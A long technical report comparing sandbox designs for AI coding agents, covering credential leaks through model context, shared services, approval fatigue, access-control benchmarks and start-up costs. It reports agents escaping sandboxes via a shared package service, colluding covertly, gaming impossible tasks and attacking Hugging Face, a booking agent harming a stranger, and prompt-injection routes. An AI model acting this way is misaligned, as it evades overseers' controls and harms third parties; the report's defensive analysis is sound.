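The plugins' own checks were a poor substitute for a sandbox. In about 62% of the scan's findings, the developer had written some check on which files the tool could open, but the scan flagged it as one an attacker could bypass. Another 36% had no check. Of the 150 confirmed cases, 38 involved bypassing an explicit check. Huang and colleagues partly blame the standard TypeScript toolkit for writing plugins, which includes no ready-made check, so developers must write their own. They suggest that each tool should declare which files it needs and that the agent's software should enforce the declaration, much as AgentBound does for whole plugins.

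Whole-agent isolation would also have kept a plugin away from the rest of the laptop if the plugin ran inside the boundary. Local plugins run outside it in Claude Cowork's revised local version and with Docker's microVMs.

### The record of custom components

Those faulty checks are consistent with Anthropic's conclusion in May 2026 that "the weakest layer is the one you built yourself". Anthropic reached it after its standard components had worked and its own additions had failed.

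Its main example is the Cowork proxy, which let data out through an approved domain that was Anthropic's own service. An outside researcher showed that files from the user's folder could end up in a stranger's account, even though the VM was working properly. Anthropic concluded that approving an address approves everything a program can do there, so the proxy has to check more than the destination. It fixed the problem by adding a second custom proxy, inside the VM, that accepts only requests belonging to the current session.

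Reports since May have added to this record. SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic's Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026) describes weaknesses in parts that Anthropic built around Cowork's VM on Windows. Anthropic doesn't consider these a security issue because an attacker would already need to be running code on the user's computer. Later in July, *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that researchers had shown Cowork getting access to files on a Mac, and that Anthropic had partly dealt with the problem.

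If custom parts are the weak ones, fine-grained designs have a problem because they need more of them. Examples include IsolateGPT's hub, the program that applies AgentBound's manifests, and the code that chooses each command's policy in *Sandlock*. Few attackers have spent time on this software. Standard components also have flaws, as the counts for Firecracker and runc show, but many people look for those flaws and publish them.

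The problem is less serious than it first appears, for two reasons. First, most fine-grained designs leave enforcement to standard components. A mistake in an AgentBound manifest, for example, gives one plugin too much access but leaves its container in place. Second, custom code tends to appear wherever something useful has to cross a boundary, however large the boundary is, and every agent needs a network connection and some credentials. The proxy that failed in Cowork, for example, belonged to a design with one large boundary.

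The number of custom programs therefore depends more on how many kinds of crossing a design allows than on how many compartments it has. A developer with 12 isolated plugins could connect them all through one broker and have only one program to test, with 12 sets of rules. However, a flaw in that broker could expose every plugin's credentials. Separate brokers would avoid this, but someone would have to write and maintain them all.

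Whichever the developer chooses, the broker needs the kind of testing that standard components get. The developers of gVisor continuously fuzz it (feed it unexpected inputs automatically) and publish the results. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no microVM software that is publicly tested this way. Cloud Hypervisor came closest, with 18 fuzz tests, including one for the component that contained its escape-type flaw. But its public test system checked that the tests would build and did not run them, and an outside security reviewer found the flaw by hand.

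## How far a compromise spreads from one compartment to the next

Advocates of large and small boundaries also disagree about lateral movement. A developer who puts the issue-tracker plugin in its own compartment expects a malicious test script in the shell to stay in the shell. Someone who prefers a single microVM around the whole agent can reply that the agent has to carry information between compartments to do its job, so they are less separate than they look. How far a compromise spreads depends on what still connects the compartments, which in the cases below was the model's context, a service that several sandboxes shared, or a credential.

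### The model's context

Suppose each of the four tools in the bug-fixing example runs in a flawless sandbox. The agent opens a settings file with the file editor, and the file's contents, including a database password, enter the context. Twenty calls later, the agent uses the plugin to explain the bug on the public tracker and quotes the settings in its comment. Each sandbox permitted its tool's action, but the password passed through the model, which is outside both sandboxes. A new sandbox for every call would not prevent this, because the context lasts from one call to the next.

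Li, Sun and colleagues (*MCPHunt*, 2026) measured how often agents spread credentials in this way when nobody is attacking them. Their agent had eight trustworthy plugins, including ones for files, databases, shell commands and a browser. The researchers planted fake credentials in realistic formats where the agent would come across them, then looked for copies in what it wrote afterwards.

The benchmark has 147 tasks. Twelve are controls that involve nothing sensitive, and the other 135 cover nine paths that data can take, such as from a web page to a local file or from a settings file to a script. Five models each produced 723 traces (records of complete runs), for a total of 3,615. Some of the runs used harmless test values for comparison.

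In tasks where the user told the agent to copy everything, GPT-5.4 spread a credential in 81% of runs, but it could hardly have followed the instruction without doing so. The rate is more useful for tasks that asked for something else, such as a summary or a report, because the agent could have done those without including any credentials. Li and colleagues call copying a credential in such a task a policy violation.

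| Model | Runs with a policy violation | Runs in which the agent completed the task |
| :- | :- | :- |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.5% | 85.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.5% | 78.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 27.1% | 77.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 36.5% | 71.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 41.3% | 92.2% |

(The last column covers every run with realistic planted credentials, including those where the user asked for a full copy.)

MiniMax-M2.7 completed the most tasks and also leaked the most, so an agent that completes more tasks does not necessarily leak less. None of the five models is among the strongest now available, and the rates for newer models could be quite different.

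Whether an agent broke the policy depended more on the path the information took than on the model. GPT-5.4 broke it in 66.7% of runs that moved information from the browser to local storage, but in none that moved it from one set of files to another. Li and colleagues suggest this may be because an agent can leave the password column out of a database query, whereas a web page arrives whole and the agent has to remove the secrets itself. Operators can therefore concentrate on a few risky combinations of tools.

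These percentages include copies between two places that the same plugin can reach, which per-plugin isolation would not separate, so they don't directly measure leaks between sandboxes. Li and colleagues also wrote the tasks themselves and put secrets where the agent would come across them, so leaks at a real company might be much rarer. On the other hand, they mainly looked for exact copies and would have missed a secret that the agent had encoded or described in other words.

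A copied credential doesn't always do harm. If the agent copies a password into a report, the boundary around the whole agent keeps the password from outsiders while the report stays in the microVM. That protection ends once somebody shares the report or a tool sends it out.

### Instructions and data-flow checks

Li and colleagues tried three levels of written instruction to reduce the spread. A general reminder about privacy only cut GPT-5.4's overall rate from 24.3% to 19.6% in one set of workspaces and had no effect on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Detailed rules with examples of safe reports and scripts worked far better, cutting GPT-5.4's rate of policy violations from 13.9% to 0.3% while the agent still completed about 80% of its tasks.

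The same rules helped the other two models less. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rate fell from 47.2% to 12.0% and MiniMax-M2.7's from 50.9% to 26.9%, counting the runs where the user had asked for a full copy. Detailed instructions add almost no overhead, so there is little reason to leave them out. But they work only when the model follows them, so they are a weak defense against prompt injection and no defense against an agent that is trying to leak information.

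A check outside the model doesn't have this problem. Li and colleagues tested a guard that tracks sensitive values the agent has read and intervenes when a later call would write them somewhere else. The tests used DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the browser path, the leakiest of the nine. Across 39 pairs of runs, the share of runs with a leak fell from 79.5% to 51.3%, with no measurable loss in completed tasks.

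This was a small pilot with one model and one path, and leaks still occurred in half the runs. A guard in everyday use would also have to identify which values are secret, which is much harder with ordinary company data than with planted strings. The principle is still right for this problem, because software that checks each call separately would allow both a permitted read and a later permitted write. To detect that together they leak a password, it has to keep a record of what the agent has already read.

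Per-call sandboxing therefore needs some record of earlier calls to limit this kind of spread. Some designs avoid the problem by restricting which components share a context. IsolateGPT, for example, gives each app its own model and controls the messages between apps.

Anthropic describes a looser version of the same idea, in which a sub-agent reads the untrusted material and returns only structured facts to the main agent. The main agent may trust the sub-agent's answer more than it would trust a web page, simply because the answer came from inside the system. An attacker who manipulates the sub-agent could then influence the main agent more than they could through the web page directly.

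Context can also outlast the sandbox. Anthropic warns that an injection may be saved in an agent's long-term memory, a project's instruction file or the state of a scheduled task, and reload every time the agent starts. Destroying the microVM after each session does not stop the injection if the next session loads the same memory. Anthropic expects that checking this material at the start of a session will have to become more common.

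In Claude Code and Cowork, Anthropic can also check what tools return before the model reads it. This adds delay and misses some attacks, but Anthropic prefers it to searching the logs afterwards, because a successful theft appears there only as an authorized call.

### The shared service in OpenAI's 2026 incident

Sandboxes that share no context may still use the same services. The most serious published case occurred at OpenAI in July 2026, during tests of how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart and ran them in separate sandboxes without internet access. But some tasks required extra software, so the sandboxes could all contact one internal package service, which fetched it from the internet.

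About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents used this service to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which the AI evaluation group METR carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research. About 700 of the agents later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

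The agents didn't have to break out of their sandboxes to communicate, because all the sandboxes had access to the same package service. METR's understanding is that the service's makers had not designed it to keep users apart, and that agents could leave messages there with the minimal permissions they needed to install software.

The agents also got out through the package service. According to OpenAI's technical report, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes on July 9. One then tried to reach the internet, and OpenAI's outbound network controls stopped it. The agent got around those controls by exploiting flaws in the package service, which was outside both the virtual machine and the network controls and had its own internet connection.

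From there the agents found Hugging Face users' credentials that were already public and shared them with one another. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four of its private code repositories. By July 19, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, which supported its virtual machines. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

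Many of the agents in the incident had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and were looking for a way to get a passing score. Most of the agents were not trying to damage anything. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from a group of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

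Communication made them much more capable. METR reports that they reached milestones no single agent could have reached, partly because some took risks that could have made them fail their own tasks but gave the others information. It also allowed one agent's bad decisions to spread. In an exchange that OpenAI published, an agent hesitated over running unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead, and it did. The package service had connected contexts that OpenAI had taken care to separate. (Some agents read the messages and refused to take part.)

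The compromise also spread from earlier agents to later ones. OpenAI took the package service offline on July 5 after agents overloaded it, closed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed testing on July 7. By the next day, agents had set up a new way to exchange messages. On July 19, agents running a different model found material that others had left in the service and used it to regain administrator control. Deleting every sandbox at the end of its task doesn't prevent this, because the shared service stays up.

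METR's figures are approximate because its investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which they call often unreliable, to analyze about 1,300 very long transcripts. They also know that their data missed a small part of the activity. The conditions were unusual, since OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, and most of the activity came from an exceptionally persistent model that it never meant to release. In later experiments, OpenAI found that its production instructions and software could make models more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same test. The lesson about shared services still holds, because a containment design has to work even when the model behaves badly.

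### Lessons for shared services

OpenAI concluded that blocking a sandbox's direct internet access is not enough if the sandbox can reach services that have their own connections. It now requires virtual machines for high-risk code and limits their network access both at the sandbox and in the surrounding cluster. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can still reach, so that they don't offer an easier route around these controls. It has removed the package service from the research environment.

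Many of the sandboxes used the same login for the service, which made it harder to secure. In June, agents turned that login into administrator access. OpenAI stopped giving the shared login to new workloads after the July 5 outage. Separate logins would have made it easier to give each sandbox different permissions and to cut off a single sandbox, though they would not have prevented every attack on the service.

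In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Green (2026), a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, criticizes OpenAI's handling of the problem more harshly. He points out that an internal team had seen an agent posting messages in late May, and that OpenAI rebuilt the service in July without patching a known flaw in the underlying operating system. He also notes that OpenAI paused some training again in September after an agent contacted an outside chatbot.

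Smaller boundaries make this problem more likely. A single agent in a microVM needs one source of packages. If the developer splits it into 12 compartments, several of them may need packages, and the easiest solution is to let them all use the same server. The developer could give each group of compartments its own copy, but would then have more servers to maintain. If compartments have to share a server, nothing that one does on it should be visible to another.

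Remote plugins raise the same issue on a larger scale, since one company's server may handle requests from thousands of customers. Li and colleagues mention a flaw in a plugin from Asana, a maker of project-management software, that exposed project data from about 1,000 organizations. A customer's own sandbox can't prevent this, because the data mix on Asana's servers.

### What an approved address permits

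A shared service can also be a public website or a product's own servers. In the Cowork incident described earlier, files went to a stranger's account through an approved Anthropic address. Anthropic now treats each allowlist entry as a "capability grant". This entry had allowed uploads to any Anthropic customer's account, and Anthropic could not simply remove it because Cowork cannot run without that address.

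The problem was also hard to fix on Anthropic's servers, because a request from Cowork looks the same there as a request from any other customer's software. The new check therefore had to go inside the VM.

For any other entry on an allowlist, the test is whether a stranger could read what the agent writes there. A site that only serves documentation is fairly safe by this test, but code-hosting sites and public issue trackers are not, because people use them to publish. Dividing the agent into compartments does help here, because the developer can approve the tracker's address for the plugin alone, so the shell and the fetcher can't post there.

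### Harm with access the agent already has

With a credential, an agent can act on somebody else's system, beyond every boundary on its own machine. In the gym-booking case mentioned earlier, an Australian man asked his AI assistant to book a full class and later to move him up a waitlist. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that the assistant did this by removing a stranger from the list. The Australian government's cybersecurity agency, ASD (2026), adds that the user had not explicitly approved the removal and that the agent could not reverse it.

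The user had asked for a better place on the list, and the agent chose how to get it, so CoSAI is only partly right to call the agent's action unprompted. No attacker was involved, and the agent was trying to help.

A virtual machine around the agent, a separate container for the booking plugin, or a new sandbox for each call would still have allowed the request, because the agent needed the gym's website to do its job. A broker could have permitted bookings and refused removals, but then the user could not have canceled his own place through the assistant either. The rule has to depend on whose place it is, and the gym's system is the natural one to check that.

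CoSAI recommends tying each action to the person the agent acts for, the thing it may change and any conditions. A sub-agent should get no more authority than the agent that started it, and the system should refuse the action if any service along the way can't apply that limit. These per-call checks can also block legitimate work, but they are the only kind of control discussed here that would have protected the stranger's place.

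CoSAI also suggests automatically suspending an agent that starts using its access in an unusual way. This would be more useful against an agent that tries one stolen password after another than against the gym assistant, which needed to remove only one person.

### A test on a simulated company network

The gym's assistant found its opportunity by accident, but other tests measure what happens when an agent sets out to move from one system to another. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models named in the title compromised the network without human help in every run they completed. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

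Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

The conditions favored the models. The institute had switched off their cybersecurity safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Thesis9 rightly cautions that the result doesn't mean anyone can use the public version to hack into a real company.

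Even so, progress has been very fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the AI Security Institute's earlier simulation, an attack on a small and weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute estimates that the 32-step attack would take a person about 20 hours. Its simulations require long chains of actions across several machines and network segments, so they directly test lateral movement.

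A company network differs from an agent sandbox in that it has to connect many people, machines and accounts, while a developer can give an agent's compartments very few connections. The result is a reason not to rely on separation alone when nobody is there to respond. It also suggests that removing an unnecessary connection may help more than strengthening the boundary on either side of it, since a capable agent has time to try every connection that remains.

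### The three routes in the bug-fixing example

Suppose the developer has put each of the agent's four tools in its own container, and only the plugin's container holds the tracker token.

| Route | What could spread | What the separate containers do | What else would help |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Context | Private code or a password, from the editor to a public comment | Nothing, because they allow both calls | Keep secrets out of the editor's reach; have a person read each comment before the plugin posts it |
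| Shared service | A message or a malicious package, from one compartment to another | Little, if the compartments share a package server | Separate servers, or one that keeps its users apart |
| Credential | Unwanted changes to other issues | Keep the token from the test script, but don't limit what the agent does with it | A token that works for one project and can't delete anything |

The kind of compromise in the first row has already happened in real software. Li and colleagues cite a prompt injection against GitHub's official plugin that let an attacker extract the contents of private code repositories. A stranger's bug report could do the same here, even though the plugin is not malicious and no container fails.

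Having a person read the comments would be practical. Only 5 of the agent's 200 calls go to the plugin, and probably just one or two of those post anything. Reading two comments is much less work than approving 120 shell commands, and a developer can judge a comment more easily. The reader might still miss a password in a long error log, so it would be sensible to search the text automatically as well.

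If the whole agent ran in one microVM with the token inside, the malicious test script could read the token, and if it found a way to send it out, the attacker could use it until somebody revoked it. With separate containers, the script can't read the token, but it can still print text that gets the agent to misuse the plugin. This attack has to go through the agent, where a person or a filter can stop it, and it no longer works once the developer ends the session and clears anything the agent has saved.

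## What each choice breaks and what it costs to run

Giving each tool in the bug-fixing agent its own container and permissions limits how far a compromise can spread. That protection is lost if the containers block so much legitimate work that the developer turns them off. Breakage therefore affects security as well as convenience, and can matter more than the extra time and memory the containers use.

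### Predicting what the agent will need

An agent inside its own microVM can install a debugger or start a second test server even if nobody planned for it. Separate rules for each tool or command take much more foresight, because the person writing them has to know what each one will need before the model has decided what to do.

It is hard to predict which software packages an agent will need. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li et al., 2026), a paper on starting sandboxes quickly, examined 6,833 sessions in which agents wrote and ran code over several turns. In 30.8% of them, the agent used new packages after its first turn. One agent first judged whether product reviews were positive, then charted the reviews and sorted them by topic, which required several more packages. Allowing downloads only at the start would have broken any such session unless the sandbox already had the later packages.

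A policy based on one successful run could block the next, though the evidence here comes from a single task. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the same programming task three times. It wrote three different solutions, which changed different numbers of files, and the runs took 402, 222 and 259 seconds.

A large boundary needs some foresight too, wherever something has to cross it. *SideKernel* compares five microVM sandboxes for Macs on 23 practical abilities. In three of them, the user can open a network port to the laptop only by naming it before the sandbox starts, which is awkward if the agent later decides to run a web server. None of the five notified programs inside the sandbox when a file changed on the laptop, so a tool that reruns the tests after every edit might miss the developer's own changes. Docker's product and SideKernel each had 19 of the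 23 abilities, and the other three had 12. (SideKernel's developer also chose the tests.)

The same paper includes an informal survey, mostly of the developer's own contacts. Of 33 people who had used a sandbox for a coding agent, 8 had trouble with ports and networking, 8 with repeating setup, and 7 with sharing files. These problems all come from openings in the boundary, so splitting the agent into more compartments could easily create more of them. But 9 of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulty.

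Process sandboxes around shell commands cause similar trouble. Users on Cursor's forum have reported that a browser-testing tool stopped working inside Cursor's sandbox, and one user said the sandbox had cut the agent off from a remote server. These reports don't establish how common such failures are. Zed, a code editor with a built-in agent, by default stops the agent from writing to the folder where the version-control program Git keeps its records. Committing a fix to the project's history normally writes there, so the agent would need an exception for a routine step.

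### Approval fatigue

When an action is blocked, coding agents often ask the user to allow it. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of these prompts. Most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless, so this high rate doesn't prove that users were careless. In OpenAI's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. An automatic reviewer, which can't tire, approved 713 of the other 720, or 99%.

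More worryingly, the more prompts users saw, the less attention they paid to each one. Suppose the bug-fixing agent has no sandbox and must ask before every edit, command and network request. If 30 of its 60 file calls are edits, the developer would see 170 prompts (120 commands, 30 edits, 15 fetches and 5 plugin calls). Reading them at 10 seconds each would take about 28 minutes. If the developer would approve 93% of them, only about 12 would call for a refusal, and those could come anywhere in the session.

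Breakage becomes a security problem when a rule that is too strict produces extra prompts and the user learns to click through them, including any caused by a prompt injection. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that many users set up blanket permissions for convenience, for example to run any shell command. Others turn off the prompts altogether. In the *SideKernel* survey, 7 of the 33 people who had tried a sandbox no longer used one, and about a quarter of the people without one said the benefit didn't seem worth the effort.

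Anthropic reports that Claude Code's process sandbox cut prompts by 84% in internal use. The same reduction would cut the bug-fixing agent's 170 prompts to about 27, which would take under five minutes to read. According to shayon.dev, Cursor's sandbox reduced interruptions by roughly 40% compared with asking about every command. The two figures come from different products and users, so they don't show that Anthropic's sandbox is better.

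Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* explains that the company chose a sandbox over "extremely granular allowlist functionality" to reduce interruptions. This is good evidence that finer rules can be impractical when a person has to handle every exception. It is weaker evidence against fine boundaries in general, since both products sandbox individual shell commands. They need fewer approval prompts because most commands share one broad set of rules.

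In Anthropic's usage data, experienced users let Claude act without asking about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted it more often, so giving fewer approvals doesn't necessarily mean supervising less. They seem to watch for an agent going off course instead of judging each step. That takes skill and attention, and Anthropic expects it to get harder as agents write more ambitious commands and people run several agents at once.

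Letting a model handle the prompts also avoids fatigue. In Claude Code's automatic mode, a quick check flags suspicious actions, and a slower one reconsiders only those. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff, the quick check alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, but the two together blocked 0.4%. At that rate, the bug-fixing agent would have about one of its 200 calls wrongly refused. The agent receives the reason for a refusal and can usually find another way, and the system calls in a person after 3 refusals in a row or 20 in total. However, the automatic mode still misses some overeager actions.

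### What stricter controls refuse

In *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, Liu (2026) measured both the attacks and the legitimate work that stricter controls stop, which prompt counts don't distinguish. The benchmark compares controls that check each tool call before it runs but do not isolate code, so they correspond to the policy part of per-call sandboxing.

The main test had 18 scripted attacks and 25 legitimate tasks. In some modes, the controls checked the caller's identity and the format of messages, then asked a simulated user to approve risky actions. In others, a gateway checked each call against a list of who could do what to which file or service. Liu's system, HCP, enforces the same rules as this access list but also keeps a record of every task. ChainCaps, another group's software, limits where an agent can send data after reading it.

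| Control | Attacks stopped, of 18 | Legitimate tasks completed, of 25 |
| :- | :- | :- |
| None | 0 | 25 |
| Identity and format checks; user approves everything | 7 | 24 |
| The same, plus a block on suspicious tool descriptions | 9 | 23 |
| The same checks, plus a block on suspicious content | 9 | 22 |
| Identity and format checks; user declines every risky action | 14 | 14 |
| Access list | 18 | 25 |
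| HCP | 18 | 25 |
| Access list with ChainCaps | 18 | 24 |

The second and fifth rows show how much the results can depend on the user. With the same software, a user who declined every risky action stopped twice as many attacks as one who approved everything, but completed only 14 of the 25 tasks. Three attacks still succeeded, and one test was inconclusive.

Some refusals came from crude rules. The identity check blocked someone from reading a note that its owner had shared with them, because it checked only who owned the note. The content filter could flag an ordinary discussion of security as an attack. ChainCaps blocked a meeting summary from being sent to a partner because the agent had read a calendar earlier, although the summary was unrelated to the calendar.

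Liu built the access list and HCP to enforce the same eight rules and designed the test around known properties of such systems. The perfect scores therefore show that the rules work as intended, but they don't rule out other ways to attack.

Liu then tried the access list and HCP with real models on 24 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated email, travel, banking and messaging services. With no controls, attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded in four sessions. The access list blocked all seven calls that served an attacker's goal in its runs, and HCP blocked all three in its runs. GPT-6.1 Sol never attempted an attacker's goal, so its runs show only how the controls affected task completion. With no attack present, it completed 19 tasks without controls, 16 with the access list and 17 with HCP.

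A follow-up with 24 new tasks and three other models found a similar loss. Without an attack, the models completed 68 of 69 scored runs with no controls, 60 of 68 with the access list and 59 of 67 with HCP. Each control lowered the completion rate by about ten percentage points. The follow-up could not show whether the controls stop attacks, because none of the models attempted the attacker's goal even without them.

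These losses are striking because Liu based the permissions on the benchmark's own solution, allowing all reading and exactly the changes that solution made. A developer writing rules for a real agent has no such solution to copy, and would have to allow more changes or break more tasks.

Liu checked 241 refused changes from the two studies and found that 219 differed in substance from the benchmark's solution, for example in the date or the recipient. The controls would still have refused these 219 if they had accepted different date formats, spellings of cities or capital letters. But Liu acknowledges that a different action isn't always wrong, since the benchmark's solution doesn't cover every acceptable way to do a task.

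Another test used real MCP servers to study data that an agent reads in one call and sends in another. It included a stricter control that blocks all further sending and saving once the agent has read a secret. It also included handles, which give the agent a reference to the secret instead of its text.

| Situation | Access list or HCP | Strict limit after reading a secret | Handles |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
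| Agent writes to a forbidden file | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Agent copies a secret to a permitted destination that shouldn't get it | Not stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Agent sends a secret that it already knows | Not stopped | Stopped | Not stopped |
| Secret has a missing or wrong label | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| Agent sends an unrelated note after reading a secret | Allowed | Refused | Allowed |
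| Agent copies a secret to an approved private file | Allowed | Refused | Allowed |

The strict limit stops more leaks because it applies regardless of what the agent is sending, so it also blocks the unrelated note. It would be a poor fit for the bug-fixing agent, which could no longer post its fix after opening a file containing a password. Handles do much better here, but one version also kept a user with a legitimate reason to see a secret from seeing it. They also depend on someone labeling the secrets correctly.

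None of these controls is slow. Liu timed a file copy, which took 2.28 milliseconds without controls, in two sets of runs.

| Control | Added time per copy | Memory growth over 1,000 copies |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Access list | 0.03–0.10 ms | 0.7 MB |
| Access list with the strict limit | 0.05–0.16 ms | 0.7 MB |
| Access list with handles | 0.10–0.17 ms | 1.3 MB |
| HCP | 0.26–0.31 ms | 7.7 MB |
| HCP with handles | 0.17–0.29 ms | 10.1 MB |
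| ChainCaps | 7.2–7.8 ms | 0.7 MB |

(Memory grew by 0.7 MB without any controls as well. ChainCaps runs inside the server that does the copying, so its time isn't strictly comparable.)

GPT-6.1 Sol typically took 4.6 seconds to answer each request in these tests. Even if checks added 8 milliseconds to each of the bug-fixing agent's 200 calls, the total delay would be only 1.6 seconds. With per-call checks like these, the refused work is a much bigger problem than the delay.

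### Start-up time and running speed

Starting a new sandbox takes longer than checking a rule. The next table gives recent figures for the main technologies.

| Technology | Start-up | Effect on running programs |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Process sandbox | About 5 ms | No measurable slowdown in a database test |
| Container | About 0.26 s | About 24% less throughput in the same test |
| gVisor | 0.32 s, plus about 3 ms per MB of saved memory to restore | 2–5 ms more per new network connection; 20–40% overhead on reading files in sequence |
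| MicroVM | About 0.1 s to a few tenths of a second | |

The first two rows come from *Sandlock*, whose developers ran their own process sandbox and Docker on the same laptop-class machine. Sivaraman and colleagues measured gVisor's start-up time on a large server, and *Caging the Agents* (2026), a paper on AI agents in health care, reports gVisor's effect on running programs. The microVM range combines times that *Sandlock* and *Tracekit Box* quote as background but did not measure. The machines and workloads differ too much to rank gVisor against microVMs.

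Process sandboxes can also slow some operations. When Sandlock's supervisor has to check each network message, it adds about 35 microseconds to a round trip. That is negligible compared with the time a web request takes, but it could matter for a program that exchanges millions of small messages.

An empty sandbox may need to download and load packages before it can do any work. Sivaraman and colleagues started a container whose files were not yet on the machine. It took 17.4 seconds to get ready, including 15 seconds to download and unpack one set of packages. Even with the packages already on disk, loading one large package into a Python program took between 1 and 2.8 seconds.

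Coding tasks can be slower still. Zheng and colleagues ran 144 of them in containers, and starting the container and the agent took 31–48% of the total time. The tasks lasted 5 to 11 minutes, so start-up often took minutes. Most of that time went on adjusting user IDs across the container's files, which totalled 2.9 to 17.3 GB per task. A container with a smaller image (the files it starts from) would presumably start much faster.

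### Memory

Memory limits how many agents can share a machine. Zheng and colleagues found that the agent's own program used about 185 MB, but running tests or installing packages could briefly raise the total to 2 to 4 GB. One task peaked at 4,060 MB but averaged only 264 MB. An operator who reserves enough memory for the peaks can fit only 32 to 64 agents on a 128 GB machine, even though the processors are mostly idle.

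Splitting an agent doesn't multiply all of this, because a container for the issue-tracker plugin doesn't need a second agent loop or a copy of the test suite. But if each compartment has a fixed memory reservation, it can't use another's spare memory. If a developer reserves 4 GB for the shell and 500 MB for each of the other three tools, a test suite that needs 4.1 GB will fail even when the other tools have memory to spare.

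Zheng and colleagues argue that large container images rule out starting extra containers for finer control of resources. They propose setting memory and processor limits for each tool call within a single container. In an early experiment, this reduced the longest delays for high-priority agents by 29% when memory was short. The limits stop a runaway test from using up the resources other work needs, but they don't stop it from reading the tracker's token.

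### The cost of 200 calls

The bug-fixing example shows when start-up time matters. The table is based on assumed start-up times of 0.15 to 0.4 seconds for a container, 0.1 to 0.3 seconds for a microVM and 0.005 seconds for a process sandbox. It is also based on the assumptions that all the files are already on the machine and that sandboxes start one after another.

| Arrangement | Sandboxes started | Total start-up time |
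| :- | :- | :- |
| One microVM for the session | 1 | 0.1–0.3 s |
| One container for each of the four tools | 4 | 0.6–1.6 s |
| A new container for each shell command | 120 | 18–48 s |
| A new container for every call | 200 | 30–80 s |
| A new process sandbox for every call | 200 | 1 s |

Running the four tools in separate containers adds almost no delay, which is consistent with AgentBound's short start-up times. IsolateGPT's longer delays came mainly from its extra models. If each model call in the bug-fixing agent takes 4.6 seconds, the calls take about 15 minutes in total, and starting 200 new containers adds 3% to 9% to that time. Many developers would find this acceptable for a background task.

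Preparing each sandbox can take far longer than starting it. Sivaraman and colleagues ran 1,535 data-analysis scripts, each in a new gVisor sandbox, and compared ways of supplying the packages. The last column applies their average to the bug-fixing agent's 120 shell commands, pessimistically assuming that every command needs packages as heavy as those the scripts needed.

| How the sandbox gets its packages | Average time until ready | 120 commands |
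| :- | :- | :- |
| Installs them each time | 17.1 s | 34 minutes |
| Loads them from one large shared image | 4.9 s | 10 minutes |
| Starts from a saved copy with common packages already in memory | 0.8 s | 1.5 minutes |

Code searches don't need these packages, so the real totals would be lower. Still, the table shows why using a new sandbox for every call is practical only if each sandbox starts with most of what its call needs. Somebody also has to predict those needs, but a wrong guess here delays the work without blocking it.

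### Reusing warm sandboxes

Systems usually avoid repeated start-ups by keeping a sandbox running between calls. Sivaraman and colleagues' system, Readie, shown in the last row of the table, instead prepares a sandbox in advance, saves its memory as a snapshot, and starts each new sandbox as a copy. The two methods have very different effects on security.

A sandbox that stays warm between calls keeps everything earlier calls left behind. The agent often needs this, for example to use a test server in call 41 that it started in call 40. But a malicious test script run in call 60 can leave a background program running or replace a tool that the agent will use in call 61. All the shell commands therefore share one boundary, however many separate calls the agent makes.

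Each copy of a clean snapshot starts without those leftovers, so the script's changes disappear with its sandbox. The test server and any edits the agent hasn't saved to a shared folder disappear too. If that folder is writable, the script can still use it to affect later calls.

Snapshots take up storage, which limits how closely they can match each task. An exact snapshot for every combination of packages in Readie's tests would have required 1,308 snapshots and 279 GB. Readie instead used 33 general snapshots, which took up 15 GB together with the remaining packages. On scripts from a source the snapshots weren't designed for, the average start time rose from 0.77 to 1.86 seconds, and one start in 20 took more than 7 seconds. A snapshot can also break a script, because some packages change how others behave even if the script doesn't require them.

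The choice of sandbox affects how long an agent's work takes. Sivaraman and colleagues recorded the code that Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote for 1,084 data-analysis tasks, then ran it again in the benchmarks' own sandboxes and in Readie. Total running time, excluding model inference, was 4.40 hours in the benchmarks' sandboxes and 3.35 hours in Readie. The gain came from start-up, which fell from 1.23 hours to 0.14.

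Operators can also share a sandbox beyond one agent's session. shayon.dev suggests extra layers of protection for those who run more than one untrusted job in the same gVisor sandbox, including separate process lists, tighter system-call filters and temporary files that disappear after each job.

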